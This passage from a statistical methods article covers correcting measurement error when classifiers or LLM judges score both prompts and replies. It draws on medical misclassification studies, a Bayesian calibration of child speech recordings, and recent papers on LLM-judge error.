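None of these simulations used a scorer for both the predictor and the outcome. Medical researchers have worked on that problem, because a patient database can contain errors in both a treatment and its result. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (Lotspeich, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) studied whether HIV patients with a laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis diagnosis are more likely to complete their treatment. The database can misrecord both facts, so auditors check some records against the original files.

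Their likelihood applies directly to prompts and replies. Let X and Y be the true toxicity of a prompt and its reply, and let X* and Y* be the scorer's labels. A pair with human labels contributes

P(X*, Y* | X, Y) × P(Y | X) × P(X).

An unlabelled pair contributes the sum of this product over the four possible combinations of X and Y. The first factor is the joint probability of both scores given both true values, and only this factor can account for shared error. To estimate it without strong assumptions, the team needs human labels for both the prompt and the reply in the same pair.

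If the team instead corrects each side separately, with labels for some prompts and for the replies in other pairs, it replaces the joint probability with P(X* | X) × P(Y* | Y). This assumes that the scorer's mistakes on a prompt are unrelated to its mistakes on the reply.

The two corrections can make an estimate much worse. In the example of prompts that name a group, a prompt's toxicity had no effect on the reply, but the scorer flagged replies to flagged prompts 7 points more often. Over all texts, the scorer catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 17.5% of harmless ones. If its errors on prompts and replies were independent, they would multiply the covariance between prompts and replies by (0.90 - 0.175)² = 0.53. The two corrections therefore divide the measured covariance of 0.0127 by 0.53, which gives 0.0241. Dividing that by the variance of true toxicity, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, gives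 an effect of 27 points.

The separate corrections turned a false gap of 7 points into one of 27, even though both used exactly the right error rates. They scaled up the gap because they treat the shared error as part of a real relationship that random mistakes have weakened.

Labeling both texts in each pair would reveal the problem, but only with a large enough sample. When both texts are harmless, the scorer wrongly flags both 4.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% if its errors were independent. A random sample of 400 pairs would include about 324 harmless ones, and the scorer would flag both texts in about 15 of them, compared with 10 if its errors were independent. Chance could easily produce or hide that difference, so estimating shared error of this size would require a few thousand pairs.

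Pairs in which both texts are toxic are even rarer, about four in a random 400. Lotspeich and colleagues deal with rare combinations by grouping records by their recorded values and auditing more records from some groups than from others. They audit in waves, using the first labels to decide which records to check next. The likelihood remains valid because the choice of records depends only on information the database already contains.

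A simpler way to correct both sides is to extend the subtraction used for a rate. Suppose the classifiers' scores for prompts and replies correlate at 0.45 across all 10,000 pairs. In 400 labelled pairs, the scores correlate at 0.47 and the human labels at 0.17. The corrected correlation is 0.45 - (0.47 - 0.17) = 0.15. The team can calculate the 0.17 only if people label both the prompt and the reply in the same pairs.

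*A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (2019) relaxes the requirement a little by letting the records with a checked outcome and those with a checked exposure overlap only partly. With no overlap, however, the team could use the labels to estimate how each true value relates to the scores, but would have to assume how the two true values relate to each other. For continuous measurements, *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) allows the two errors to be correlated with each other and with the true values, again using a subset in which both true values are known.

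If the team can label only the replies, it should measure how the scorer's errors on them vary with the prompt scores, instead of applying an average error rate. In the notation of the first section, correcting for this removes cov(e, f) and cov(T, f) and leaves cov(e, U), the link between the scorer's errors on prompts and the true toxicity of replies. In the example that link is zero, so the false gap would disappear, but it would remain if replies to prompts that name a group really were more toxic. Random errors in the prompt scores would still weaken the estimate.

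### Bayesian calibration of the speech recordings

Gautheron and colleagues used the same classifier to count children's and adults' speech in their recordings, and corrected for error in both counts. They had about 11,200 hours of audio from 217 children, and people had labelled 27.6 hours. Prediction-powered inference was impractical because it would have required complete human labels for many of the day-long recordings, but people had labelled only short clips.

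Their method joins two models. One describes behavior, such as how a child's speech depends on age and on the speech of adults. The other describes how often the classifier assigns each kind of speaker's vocalizations to each of the four categories. The labelled clips help estimate these rates, which can vary between recordings. The method estimates the true counts and the behavioral effects together, so uncertainty about the classifier carries over into the results.

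The correction greatly improved the counts. For women's speech, agreement with estimates from the human labels rose from 0.15 to 0.85 for VTC and from 0.02 to 0.81 for LENA, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correction also changed some estimated effects. Before it, children without siblings seemed to hear about 40% less speech from other children than children with siblings did. Afterwards, the estimated difference was about 67%, which is more plausible for families in which siblings are the main source of such speech.

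VTC and LENA gave different results for the link between adults' speech and the child's, and the method did not resolve the difference. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that classification errors affect such direct correlations the most, and that a real effect is hard to tell apart from confusion of a similar size. A variable that the classifier didn't measure, such as the number of siblings, makes the two easier to tell apart. The difficulty with direct correlations is discouraging for studies of prompts and replies, which usually examine a direct correlation between two scores.

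They call the approach effective but not foolproof, mainly because it depends on how well they have modeled the classifier. Their model assumes that speech from different people simply adds up, although people talk over one another, and that the error rates don't depend on the child's age. It also assumes that the human labels are correct. Early trials suggested that the model would not work with fewer than 28 hours of labels, and four teams had needed three years to label 20 of those hours.

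Gautheron and colleagues recommend a less demanding alternative for most researchers. The researcher simulates data with no true effect, adds errors at the classifier's estimated rates and runs the planned analysis. If the simulated data often produce an effect as large as the real one, classification errors could explain the finding.

### Recent methods for LLM judges

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 correct for the errors of LLM judges, mostly to estimate how often a model fails. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's true positive rate (the share of real failures it flags) and false positive rate (the share of acceptable replies it flags). From these, the test calculates the flag rate the judge would produce if the model's failure rate were exactly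 at the limit, then lowers that flag rate to allow for uncertainty.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of acceptable replies. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5% of replies. With 10,000 judged replies and 400 human labels, including 40 failures, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 11.5% of replies, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 7.7%.

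The test assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the labelled and unlabelled replies. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, it kept the risk of passing an unsafe model near the intended 5%. It was better at recognising safe models than a test on the human labels alone, but only when the judge was good enough. Prediction-powered inference was usually better still. Feng and colleagues accept this disadvantage because their method shows what kind of mistakes a judge makes, which helps in choosing a judge.

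Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate together with the judge's true and false positive rates. With few human labels, these estimates can be implausible, so the method restricts each of the judge's rates to a range derived from those labels. This makes the estimated failure rate more stable but can bias it if either of the judge's actual rates lies outside its range. When 10% of replies are failures, a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate causes nine times as much error in the estimated failure rate as an equal mistake in the true positive rate.

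In experiments, the constraints reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as *PPI++*. Splitting the replies by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method uses the same human labels to set the ranges and to make the estimate. This worked in the experiments, but the theory does not cover it.

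Asking a model to judge the same answer repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the main set of questions, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

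A standard statistical model assumes that the ratings are independent, so it treats this consistency as evidence of accuracy. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and question set. Zhang and Martinez propose a model that allows for correlation between ratings, and its intervals included the human-label value in 31 of the 42 combinations. Seven of the 11 misses came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, a problem the method can't detect without human labels. The new model also underestimated error rates in simulations with very high correlations.

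Among judges that accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, human labels for 10% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The true gain is probably smaller, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled answers so that the share of right ones nearly matched the share in the full set.

None of these three methods covers classifier error in both the behavior and its proposed explanation. The first two estimate a single failure rate. Zhang and Martinez extend theirs to the effect of a treatment, but they assume that the treatment is known and doesn't change the judge's error rates. In the experiment with inserted insults, the judge may make more mistakes on replies that quote the insults, which would violate the second assumption. A team could still use any of the three methods there by estimating the judge's error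 rates separately for each condition, with enough human labels in both.
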